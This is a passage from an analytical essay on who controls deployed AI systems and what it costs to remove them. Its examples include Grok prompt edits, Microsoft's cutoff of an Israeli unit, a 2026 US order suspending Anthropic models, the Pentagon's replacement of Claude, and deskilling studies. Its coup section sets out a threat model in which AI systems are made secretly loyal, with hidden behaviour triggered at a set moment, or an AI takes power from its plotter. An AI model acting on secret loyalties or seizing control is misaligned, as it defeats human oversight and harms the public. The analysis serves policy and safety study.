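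Musk could therefore change Grok's answers for all its users within a day, but he couldn't control the change precisely. Outsiders could measure the change because they had the old prompts. If xAI had retrained the model instead, the published prompts would have looked the same, and the reporters would have needed answers saved from before the retraining to measure the change.

### Microsoft and an Israeli military unit

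On 6 August 2025, the Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store phone calls collected through mass surveillance of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Seven weeks later, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had cut off some of the unit's storage and AI services.

Smith's *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* explains that Microsoft's terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians, but that the company doesn't read its customers' data to investigate alleged violations. Microsoft instead examined its own accounts, contracts and messages, which supported parts of the Guardian's report. Smith thanked the Guardian because some of its sources had information that Microsoft couldn't access. Microsoft could have withdrawn the service at any time, but it didn't know it had a reason to.

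By then, the unit seems to have moved the recordings. According to Guardian reporting quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF’s access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*, the data appears to have left Microsoft's Dutch data centre within days of the first article. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud, and neither Amazon nor the army commented. If the sources are right, Microsoft's decision deprived the unit of a supplier and caused it some trouble, but probably didn't end the surveillance. The same competition among cloud companies that protects a customer cut off unfairly would have protected this unit too.

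### The US order of June 2026

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a government order to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced that the company would turn off both models for everyone. Anthropic couldn't block only foreign nationals at short notice, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

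Officials feared that hostile users could bypass the models' safeguards and use the models for cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that the technique it had seen found only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. It objected to the recall of a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over such a narrow problem.

The US Commerce Department gave the order in a private letter, as it had often done to restrict particular chip exports to China. The government didn't publish the letter or its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the order's breadth unprecedented. Mayer Brown points out that in three opinions issued between 2009 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely was not an export. Congress was still considering a bill that would give the department power over remote access.

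Two weeks later, the government let more than 100 US companies and agencies use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic had restored Fable worldwide by the next day. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the company said it would let federal authorities test its most advanced models before release. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Fox Business, 2026) says it wasn't clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

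The British bank's assistant would have stopped working on the first evening, though neither the bank nor any of its suppliers wanted this. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so a bank that had tested its assistant with one of them could have switched quickly.

OpenAI limited the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6, on 26 June at the government's request, and reportedly got permission for a broad release on 8 July. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that companies now need approval in practice, even though an executive order of 2 June disclaimed mandatory licensing. It warns, as a hypothetical, that a president could secretly give one party early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the other. It accepts that the restriction on Mythos may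 have been legitimate.

Anthropic also thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a transparent process set out in law. Otherwise, a company's executives would make the final decision on releasing a product that might endanger people in other countries. The disagreement is mainly over whether anyone can check the officials who use that power.

### Can rulers do without people who might refuse?

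Nobody can seize a country alone. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to remove Mikhail Gorbachev, but the KGB's Alpha Group refused to storm the Russian parliament building and the coup collapsed within days. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this check. Their argument has roughly four steps:

1. Rulers, including dictators, need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate.
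2. AI becomes able to do enough of these people's work.
3. A small group makes AI systems loyal to itself, openly or secretly, or gets exclusive access to the most powerful ones.
4. The group can then take power even if almost everyone else objects.

Davidson and colleagues think leaders of the most advanced AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to try to seize power using AI, and that this could happen in established democracies. They focus mainly on AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattacks.

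A ruler needs enough people to cooperate, but not everyone, so refusal often fails. In 1989, the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead troops against the protesters in Beijing, and the leadership sent the troops under other officers.

Even so, needing fewer people makes a plot much safer for the plotters. Suppose each person who knows about the plot has a 1% chance of exposing it. If it takes 100 people, the chance that at least one talks is 63%. If AI cuts the number to ten, the chance falls to just under 10%. These numbers are only an illustration, because real plotters choose people they trust, and they influence one another. Still, AI might weaken the check long before it replaces everyone.

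Some evidence supports the second step. Maven let a US Army corps do its targeting with a tiny fraction of the staff once needed, and Chinese police departments hired fewer officers after they bought facial recognition. But people still carried out the strikes and the arrests. A ruler also needs people to repair power lines, transport food and maintain the data centres that run the AI. These workers may not be able to organise a labour strike in the few days a coup takes, but they could make a country very hard to govern for years. A ruler would need capable robots as well as software to do without them.

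The third step depends on who can alter the AI. A general who wants an unlawful order carried out has to persuade or replace officers one at a time, while one edit to Grok's prompt changed its answers to all users. Companies train their models to refuse some harmful requests, which could provide a new check. However, someone who controls the training can remove those refusals.

An AI's obedience may be harder to secure than this suggests. Musk wanted Grok to be less "woke", and about a third of its answers moved the other way. A plotter would need far more reliable control than that, in situations that nobody could fully rehearse. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of the argument on the forum LessWrong, adds that the plotter would have to trust the AI to seize power and couldn't easily use people to keep it under control. The plotter might therefore lose power to the AI. That risk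 could deter a cautious person, but the loss wouldn't help anyone else.

Secret loyalty is the hardest kind of control to rule out. Users noticed the May change to Grok the same day because it showed up in answers to unrelated questions. But if someone trained a model to behave normally until a particular moment, ordinary use before then wouldn't reveal its loyalty.

### Rival suppliers, downloadable models and courts

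A group with the only powerful AI system would have a large advantage, but today several companies have systems of similar ability. If one company's leaders tried to seize power, a government could use a rival's models to defend itself. Suppliers can also refuse to take part, as Microsoft did with the Israeli unit and Anthropic did when it wouldn't let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare.

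Rivalry between AI companies gives less protection against a government, which can look for another supplier or put pressure on all of them. It also doesn't stop access from being concentrated within a company, which Davidson and colleagues treat as a separate problem. Five companies could sell equally good models while a few people at one of them used a stronger version that neither the public nor most of their colleagues had seen.

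Downloadable (open-weight) models spread control more widely. Once a bank has downloaded one, the maker can't alter or withdraw that copy. The bank would then replace Anthropic in the model row of its map. If the bank also owned the computers, it could have worked through June 2026 without interruption.

How much protection this gives depends on how good the downloadable models are. They are improving, and in November the Bank of England listed them among the areas where AI had advanced notably since July. But a company can still keep its strongest model to itself, so downloadable models may be weaker than the best ones.

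A bank that sorts loan applications loses little by using a slightly older model. In a conflict, an older model could be a serious disadvantage if the newest one found a way into government computers that older models couldn't detect. Equal access to models also wouldn't mean equal power, because a group with 100 times as many chips as its opponents can run about 100 times as many copies of the same model.

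A government that runs a downloadable model on its own computers can use it for mass surveillance, and no supplier can refuse or cut off access. Downloadable models therefore protect people better against a domineering company or a foreign government than against their own rulers. Users still depend on whoever trains the next version, and any secret loyalty in a model would be copied with it.

Courts can stop a government as well as a company, and a Dutch court stopped the government's use of SyRI. But courts are often slow. Robodebt ran for more than four years before a test case ended it. One of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the June order, but the order lasted only 18 days, and Mayer Brown still described the case as pending on the day the controls ended. A judge can issue an emergency ruling within hours, but only if someone affected knows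 about the order and can bring a case, which is harder when the government keeps its reasons secret.

A judge also relies on other people to enforce a ruling. The Dutch government accepted the SyRI ruling, but during a coup, police and soldiers would have to choose between obeying the court and obeying the person giving them orders. If AI systems had taken over their work, enforcement would depend on whoever could change those systems' instructions.

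## What it costs to take the system out

A court can order a government office to stop using an AI system, but the office will still have cases to decide the next day. The cost of removing the system, or exit cost, depends partly on what the office wants to get back.

### Three kinds of exit

Suppose a city's welfare office uses one company's software to choose which claims to investigate, and the city council wants to stop using the software.

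The council could have another company's software score the claims. It would no longer depend on the first company, but the office still couldn't choose cases without software.

It could return the work to people, with caseworkers reading the claims and choosing which to investigate.

Or it could try to restore the earlier division of authority. Before the software, perhaps a caseworker could drop a weak case on their own judgement, and a claimant could argue with someone with the power to change the result.

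Returning the work to people doesn't necessarily restore their authority. If managers order the rehired caseworkers to investigate everyone who would have passed the old cut-off score, the caseworkers do the software's work by hand and have no more authority than before. The council could also keep the software and restore much of the caseworkers' authority by letting them set the cut-off and drop cases freely.

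### An outage and a permanent removal

Surviving a short failure is weak evidence that an office could manage without its system. Suppose an office receives 10,000 cases a day, and its staff can handle 2,000 of them by hand. If the system fails for five days, 8,000 cases a day go undecided, leaving a backlog of 40,000. The backlog starts to shrink only once the system is working again and the office can handle 12,000 cases a day. That is 2,000 more than arrive, so the backlog takes 20 days to clear.

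The office gets through the outage by making people wait, but it can't do that forever. Each member of staff handles about 3.3 cases a day by hand, so removing the system permanently would take 3,000 staff, five times as many as the office has. If the office switched the system off and then added 20 trained people every working day, it would take 120 working days to add the other 2,400. By then the backlog would be 480,000 cases, and 3,000 staff could only keep up with new ones. Hiring before the switch-off would avoid the backlog, but the office would have to pay for the system and the growing staff at the same time.

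These figures hold only if the 600 staff remember how to decide a case without the system, and if the office still has original documents to read, a phone line to claimants, and supervisors who can settle hard cases. An office under pressure to save money will be tempted to drop all of these, because paying for something nobody uses looks wasteful.

Even when a replacement is ready, a hospital or an army may need months of security and safety checks to certify it before anyone can use it.

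Competition can make an AI system hard to remove for as long as rivals keep theirs. If two lenders both approve loans in a minute and one goes back to taking two days, it will lose customers to the other, so both may keep a system they would rather drop. Armies face the same pressure because they also have rivals, but welfare offices don't.

Some people also benefit from keeping the system. The supplier would lose a contract, managers would lose savings they have already budgeted for, and staff might lose tools they have built their work around. These groups know what they would lose, but most of the people who would benefit from removing it, such as future claimants with wrong scores, don't yet know who they are. Changing supplier is easier in this respect because the new supplier has a strong reason to lobby for it, while few companies make money when an office goes back to caseworkers.

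### Arthur's model of lock-in

The cost of removing a system can also depend on what others have chosen. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist W. Brian Arthur modelled people who choose one at a time between two technologies, each of which becomes more useful as more people adopt it. A popular AI system could become more useful in this way because more workers know how to use it and more software works with it.

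Suppose technology A is worth 10 to a newcomer, plus 1 for each person who has already adopted it, and B is worth 12, plus 1 for each of its own adopters. If A has five adopters and B has two, A is worth 15 and B is worth 14. So once A leads by three adopters, every newcomer chooses A, which increases its lead.

If everyone had these payoffs, A would never get ahead, because the first person would take B. Arthur's model therefore has two kinds of people, who arrive in random order. Suppose the second kind gets 12 from A and 10 from B, plus the same benefit from numbers. Until one technology leads by three, everyone takes their own favourite (assuming they also do so when the payoffs are equal). If the two kinds are equally common, one technology gets that lead after nine arrivals on average, and everybody takes it from then on. Even if 60% of people prefer B, A wins about 23% of the time,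 because enough of its supporters happen to arrive early.

Once 100 people have adopted system A and nobody has adopted system B, a newcomer who prefers B gets a payoff of 110 from A and only 12 from B. If the other 100 had all chosen B, the newcomer would get 112 from it. People who prefer B would gain if everyone switched together, but not by switching alone. A government that wanted its offices to leave a dominant system might therefore have to move them all at once.

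Economists disagree about how often this traps people with a worse technology. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that the evidence for a famous example, the QWERTY keyboard, was poor. The simple version of the model also leaves out that the owner of a better product can pay early customers to choose it until it catches up. Customers can sometimes put a different LLM behind the same software and keep most of the benefit of wide use.

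### Why the Pentagon ordered Claude's removal

In 2026, US military leaders ordered their forces to stop using Anthropic's Claude, which defence and intelligence agencies had been using since 2024. In November 2024, Anthropic announced an alliance with Palantir and Amazon's cloud business to bring Claude to classified systems, according to Genbeta's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). Until early 2026, Claude was the only AI model the Pentagon had authorised for classified work.

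In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) says that Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare. Anthropic also thought existing law didn't anticipate what AI could do with information about Americans. Defense Secretary Hegseth said the Pentagon had other suppliers, who would never hold a veto over it.

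Anthropic had no technical way to enforce the restrictions. It couldn't see what the military asked Claude, and it couldn't alter or shut down a model after delivering it. The government offered no evidence to the contrary in court. The Pentagon therefore had more control over its copy of Claude than a bank has over a model it uses through a supplier's cloud. But the Pentagon had no other LLM on its classified networks, and it depended on Anthropic for newer versions of Claude.

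Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, says he became alarmed after the US raid in January that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. By his account in Ma (2026), *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the raid had used Claude, and he wondered what would happen if the software refused to work during the next one. Anthropic told Axios that it had not discussed Claude's use in specific operations with the Pentagon, or with partners outside routine technical conversations (Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*). The two sides dispute what the question meant, but a military with only one supplier has good reason to worry about whether that supplier will cooperate.

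On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk" or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The court later pointed out that these threats were hard to reconcile, because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

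Anthropic refused. On the 27th, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology at once, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. Two days later, a Pentagon memo gave all the department's offices 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products.

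The United States went to war with Iran the day after Trump's order, and the military kept using Claude in the war. In February, a senior official had admitted to Axios that Claude would be hard to replace quickly because other companies were "just behind" in specialised government work. Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026) reports that Elon Musk's xAI had recently agreed to let the military use Grok on classified systems, but sources doubted that Grok could fully replace Claude.

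### The court cases

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the orders on 26 March and ruled on 27 August that they were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism of the government.

On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington considering the other law reached the opposite conclusion, voting two to one to uphold the designation and reject the claim of retaliation. The majority accepted the Pentagon's concern that a model with too many constraints could shut down unexpectedly and cause an operation to fail (Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)). Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

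Neither case could have forced the Pentagon to keep Claude. Even Lin, who ruled for Anthropic, wrote that the department was free to choose its supplier, and the March injunction expressly let it switch to another. Amodei had also repeatedly offered to help with the handover, so the delay must have had another cause.

### Seven months to change supplier

Some civilian agencies stopped using Claude almost immediately. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models within about a week. On 2 March the health department told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". Most organisations would want to do this before a removal order arrives. These agencies had presumably built less software around Claude than the military had.

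Within days, ten defence start-ups backed by the investor J2 Ventures were also replacing Claude for defence work, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. Some companies may have gone further than the law required. Government lawyers later told the California court that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon (Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*).

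Replacing Claude at the Pentagon involved more than installing another model, a step that a source close to Palantir called "simple" in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. Staff also had to disconnect Claude from each piece of software that used it, and every replacement needed security approval. Lauren Kahn, the automation-bias researcher and a former Pentagon official, said that even installing Microsoft Office there takes months.

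Reuters interviewed Pentagon staff, former officials and contractors for a March report that Air Force Times published. Many thought Claude was better than the alternatives and resented the order. Some were deliberately slow to replace it because they were still using it to build automated workflows, and developers didn't want to lose agents they had made to search large amounts of data. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay, hoping the two sides would settle before the deadline. Contractors were considering removing Claude in a way that would let them bring it back quickly.

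Staff went back to doing some tasks themselves. One official said employees were using Excel to search large datasets that they had previously queried with Claude. Maven, the military's targeting software, needed more work. Palantir would have to rebuild parts of it because it contained prompts and workflows that developers had built with Anthropic's coding tool.

Joe Saunders, chief executive of the contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. By that estimate, the Pentagon would have finished between March and September 2027.

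In June, the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems (Tech Times, 2026, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*). One part of the department, the National Security Agency, had even taken on more of Anthropic's technology. It had begun to use an earlier version of the Mythos model, according to news reports from around April cited in the California ruling. By 23 June, parts of the agency had lost access to Mythos 5 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*).

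On 10 September, nine days after the 180-day deadline, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October, a Pentagon official announced that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products.

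The BBC's sources contradict Michael about Maven. According to Genbeta's summary of the BBC report, Claude was still inside Maven more than a month after Hegseth's deadline. Former defence officials and contractors said the military had used Claude until late September for intelligence work and operations against Iran. Most were anonymous, and the former officials may not have seen the latest version of the software. Michael had an interest in making the removal look smooth. He may also have counted Maven as finished once its main functions had moved, with a few older workflows still using Claude. Palantir's usage records would probably settle the question, but neither account cites them.

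Even counting to the later date, the Pentagon took a little over seven months from Trump's order, about half of Saunders' estimate. It may have sped up certification, or Saunders may have meant replacing whole systems, not just the model inside them. The Pentagon also had unusual advantages that a hospital would mostly lack, including a huge budget, several rival companies eager for the work, and a president who had publicly committed himself to the removal.

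The change's effect on the quality of the work is harder to determine. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster. Another official told Vincent that Claude at home could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. This official mostly attributed the difference to features, such as agents, that the Pentagon's own platform lacked, so the comparison isn't good evidence about the models. Kahn worried that users had learned to check for Claude's typical mistakes and might miss the different ones that a new model makes. The Pentagon could test this by planting known errors in both models' output, but it has not published any results from such a test.

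The Pentagon set out only to change supplier, and it did. Analysts who used Claude to summarise intelligence now use another company's model, and the officers who approve targets have no more time or information than before. Michael concluded that relying on a single model had been a mistake, and the department now uses several. That makes it easier to change supplier again, but no easier to do the work without LLMs.

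### Do people lose the skills?

Returning work to people is much harder if they have forgotten how to do it. The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on screen. They compared colonoscopies the doctors performed without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

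The doctors may have come to rely on the AI to direct their attention, but the study can't establish this because it didn't randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for three months. The clinics were also much busier in the later period, with 1,382 colonoscopies compared with 795. Even when the doctors used AI in that period, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, below their earlier rate without it. Randomised trials have generally found that this kind of AI raises detection, so something else had probably changed too, such as the patients or the workload. The study also doesn't show whether the doctors would have recovered after a few weeks without AI.

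Research on pilots suggests that some skills last better than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying skills were a little rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble keeping track of where the aircraft was without a map display, working out the next step, and recognising a failed instrument. If this holds for other work, offices could find it especially hard to go back to working without automation, because nearly all office work is mental.

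Newer trials have randomly assigned people to use AI and then taken it away. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports one such trial with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised maths with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse on a later exam without AI. Another group used a version that gave hints designed by teachers instead of full answers. They did even better on the practice problems and scored about the same on the exam as students who never had AI.

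In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had 52 software developers, mostly early in their careers, learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those who could use an AI assistant scored 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for those who couldn't, and they weren't significantly faster. Developers in the AI group who asked the assistant to explain ideas instead of just writing the code tended to score higher.

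Both trials tested people who were learning something new, so they show that AI can stop people from learning a skill, not that experts lose one they already have. For an institution, the failure to learn may be the more serious problem. Experts who are out of practice can relearn, but if they retire and their successors never learned to work without AI, nobody will be left to teach the skill.

Even a partial loss of the ability to work by hand could make the system much harder to remove. If the 600 staff in the earlier example became a fifth slower at manual work, they could handle 1,600 cases a day instead of 2,000. A five-day outage would be only slightly worse, with a backlog of 42,000 cases that takes 21 days to clear. But removing the system permanently would require 3,750 staff, 750 more than before.

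### Klarna and the school bans

Some organisations have brought people back after relying on AI, or restricted a tool already in wide use. In early 2024, the Swedish payments company Klarna introduced a customer-service assistant built with OpenAI. Klarna said the assistant had handled two-thirds of its chats in the first month and done the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting human agents again so that customers could always speak to a person.

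Klarna returned only some of the work to people, and the assistant kept answering most of the chats. This was fairly easy because Klarna could hire from a large labour market, and new agents needed little training and no professional licence. Klarna had also relied on outside firms for much of its customer service, so it didn't have to rebuild a whole department. Unhappy customers gave the company a commercial reason to act, which a welfare office wouldn't have because its claimants can't leave.

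In September 2026, the two largest U.S. school districts restricted students' use of generative AI. New York City announced a ban for elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026).

The districts could do this because schools still had the means to teach without AI. ChatGPT had been public for less than four years, so most teachers had taught without it, and students could still write essays by hand and solve problems on paper. No school needed to hire five times as many teachers, because AI had been doing the students' work, not the school's. The districts' main competitors were schools whose students kept using AI, and any disadvantage to the districts would take years to show.

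A district has much less control over what students do at home, so these bans may change homework less than they change lessons. They may also not last. New York City blocked ChatGPT on school devices and networks in January 2023, then lifted the restriction four months later.

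## Rules and safeguards that keep decisions reversible

Schools could restrict chatbots quickly because teachers still knew how to work without them. An institution that wants to be able to give up a system it depends on has to plan for that, preferably before it buys the system. These are the main safeguards, in the order in which they act:

| When | Safeguard | What it protects | What it costs | How it fails |
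|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adoption | Limits on what software may decide | Decisions nobody can undo | Speed and savings | A person signs whatever the software proposes |
| | Exit terms in the contract | Data, and time to switch | A higher price | The supplier goes bankrupt or a government stops it |
| | End date for the authorisation | The choice to stop | A new review each time | Renewal becomes routine |
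| During use | Human oversight | Individual cases | Staff time | Reviewers approve almost everything |
| | Hard limits | Against large, fast losses | Halts when nothing is wrong | Nobody connects the limit to the system |
| | Logs | The means to trace a mistake | Storage, and some privacy | Nobody reads them |
| | Appeal | People wrongly affected | Staff, and slower decisions | People don't know about the decision |
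| After a failure | Tested manual fallback | Urgent work | Training and practice | Skills fade between tests |
| | Duty to restore | People already harmed | Repayments and rework | The harm is permanent |

### Limits on what software may decide

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. The January 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It sets no minimum review time and doesn't list the evidence a person must see. US officials say the right level depends on the weapon and the situation, and that human judgement doesn't require manual control of the weapon. An officer who spends ten minutes on each target could meet this standard, and so could a commander who sends drones over an area for a day and lets them pick out vehicles.

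The directive also requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary can waive this if there is an urgent military need. It covers weapons, so it may not apply to software such as Maven, which proposes targets for a person to approve. An army could make "appropriate" testable by requiring evidence from outside the system and a minimum score on tests with planted errors.

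China and the United States affirmed on 16 November 2024 that they would "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This rules out a launch by software alone, but it doesn't cover the information that leads to the decision. A president with six minutes to act on an AI summary of radar warnings would still be making the decision. France and Britain have a broader policy of human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons, which seems to cover the summary too. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that many experts, including former military officials, worry that false or corrupted data could lead to a hasty launch.

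*Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, a UN General Assembly resolution of 1 December 2025, quotes both policies. It demands human control over the whole system of nuclear command and communications, and urges nuclear states to publish doctrines that bar software from initiating a decision to launch. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, but General Assembly resolutions don't bind states. According to the United Nations, the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and RSIS, an institute in Singapore, notes that no nuclear power voted in favour. Britain, France and the United States opposed a demand close to policies they had already announced. They may have objected to other parts of the text, or to outsiders setting rules for their arsenals.

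In early December 2026, the 75 countries in the treaty banning nuclear weapons again called for keeping those weapons under human control, but the nuclear powers didn't attend their conference (Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026)).

No treaty specifically limits autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. In November 2026, the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate one. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). But the convention works by consensus, so any state can block a decision. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough.

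In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes the last night of the talks. He works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. At about 2 a.m., the draft would have had states "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions.

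Government experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting a text on autonomous weapons, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called this a "significant achievement" but admitted that people could see the glass as half empty (Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026)). Three weeks earlier, 163 countries had voted for a General Assembly resolution on the weapons (Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026)). The General Assembly can pass a resolution by majority vote, but the resolution can't bind the countries that build the weapons.

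The European Union's AI Act sets some binding limits on civilian uses of AI. Since February 2025, it has banned systems that predict, based solely on profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. A police force could try to get around the word "solely" by having an officer review the file, so the ban's effect depends on how strictly courts judge that officer's contribution.

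### Contract terms and end dates

A contract for an AI system should give the customer its data in a usable form, notice before the supplier changes the model, and a period in which the old version keeps running. It should also cover the prompts and workflows that staff build around the model, which were among the things the Pentagon had to rebuild when it removed Claude. These terms cost money because the supplier has to support an old version for customers who may be leaving.

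Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms to have an exit strategy for suppliers of critical functions and to write an adequate transition period into their contracts. In November 2025, European regulators named 19 technology companies, including Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses, as critical suppliers and put them under direct supervision. The regulators can fine a company that refuses to cooperate up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day it refuses, for up to six months.

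British regulators got similar powers in January 2025, but they can use them only on companies that the Treasury designates. In April, Bruce (2026) reported in *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* that the powers were still unused and that the chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee couldn't understand the delay. By November, regulators had begun to supervise large cloud companies directly. This supervision doesn't automatically cover the company that makes the model, which may not be the cloud company.

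A contract also can't protect a customer from a government. The US order of June 2026 left Anthropic no time to notify anyone, however good their terms were.

An end date for the authorisation means that the people who benefit from a system have to produce the evidence for keeping it. A welfare office's system would stop after, say, two years unless somebody persuaded the council to renew it. Without an end date, the office keeps the system until somebody persuades the council to remove it.

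But renewal can become a habit. Congress passed Section 702, a US surveillance law, with an end date in 2008, then renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. The council would have even less choice if the office could no longer work without its system, because letting the system lapse would halt payments. The council could guard against this by requiring the office to pass a test of manual work before each renewal.

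### Oversight, limits, logs and appeals

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, which include many used for credit, welfare and policing, to be designed so that people can "effectively" oversee them. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, reject its output and stop it safely. The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May the EU's negotiators agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The article doesn't cover military systems.

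The article is unusual in naming automation bias and requiring that overseers be able to stay aware of it. But overseers who are aware of the bias can still miss errors, and the article sets no minimum rate for catching them. Green's objection that overseers often can't do what such policies ask therefore still applies.

For remote facial recognition, Article 14 also requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If each misses 40% of wrong matches and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 16%. But if they look at the same blurred picture and high match score, they will often make the same mistake, and the second person will add little. Governments can also exempt the police and border guards from the requirement if they consider it disproportionate.

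US trading rules use hard limits instead of individual review. The market access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010, requires brokers to check every order against preset credit or capital limits before it reaches an exchange. The broker must control these checks directly, and its chief executive must certify them every year. Knight Capital was the first firm the SEC punished under the rule. It had a $2 million limit but had left it unconnected, and it paid $12 million.

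Exchanges add a second layer by pausing trading in a single share for five minutes after a sharp move, and by halting the whole market if the S&P 500 falls by 7%, 13% or 20% in a day. A 7% fall triggered the halt on four days in March 2020, and trading resumed 15 minutes later each time. These limits respond only to the kind of movement their designers anticipated, and the single-share pause was not triggered by the gradual fall in Wang and Saxena's simulation. A broker's limit can also be far too high to protect a small investor from a faulty agent.

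Logs let investigators find the cause of a bad decision and the other people it affected, though they don't prevent the decision. Once the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, organisations will have to keep any logs they control for at least six months. That may be too short. Robodebt ran for more than four years, so an agency with only the last six months of logs couldn't have used them to find the scheme's first victims. Someone also has to act on what the logs record, and nobody at Knight acted on the 97 emails.

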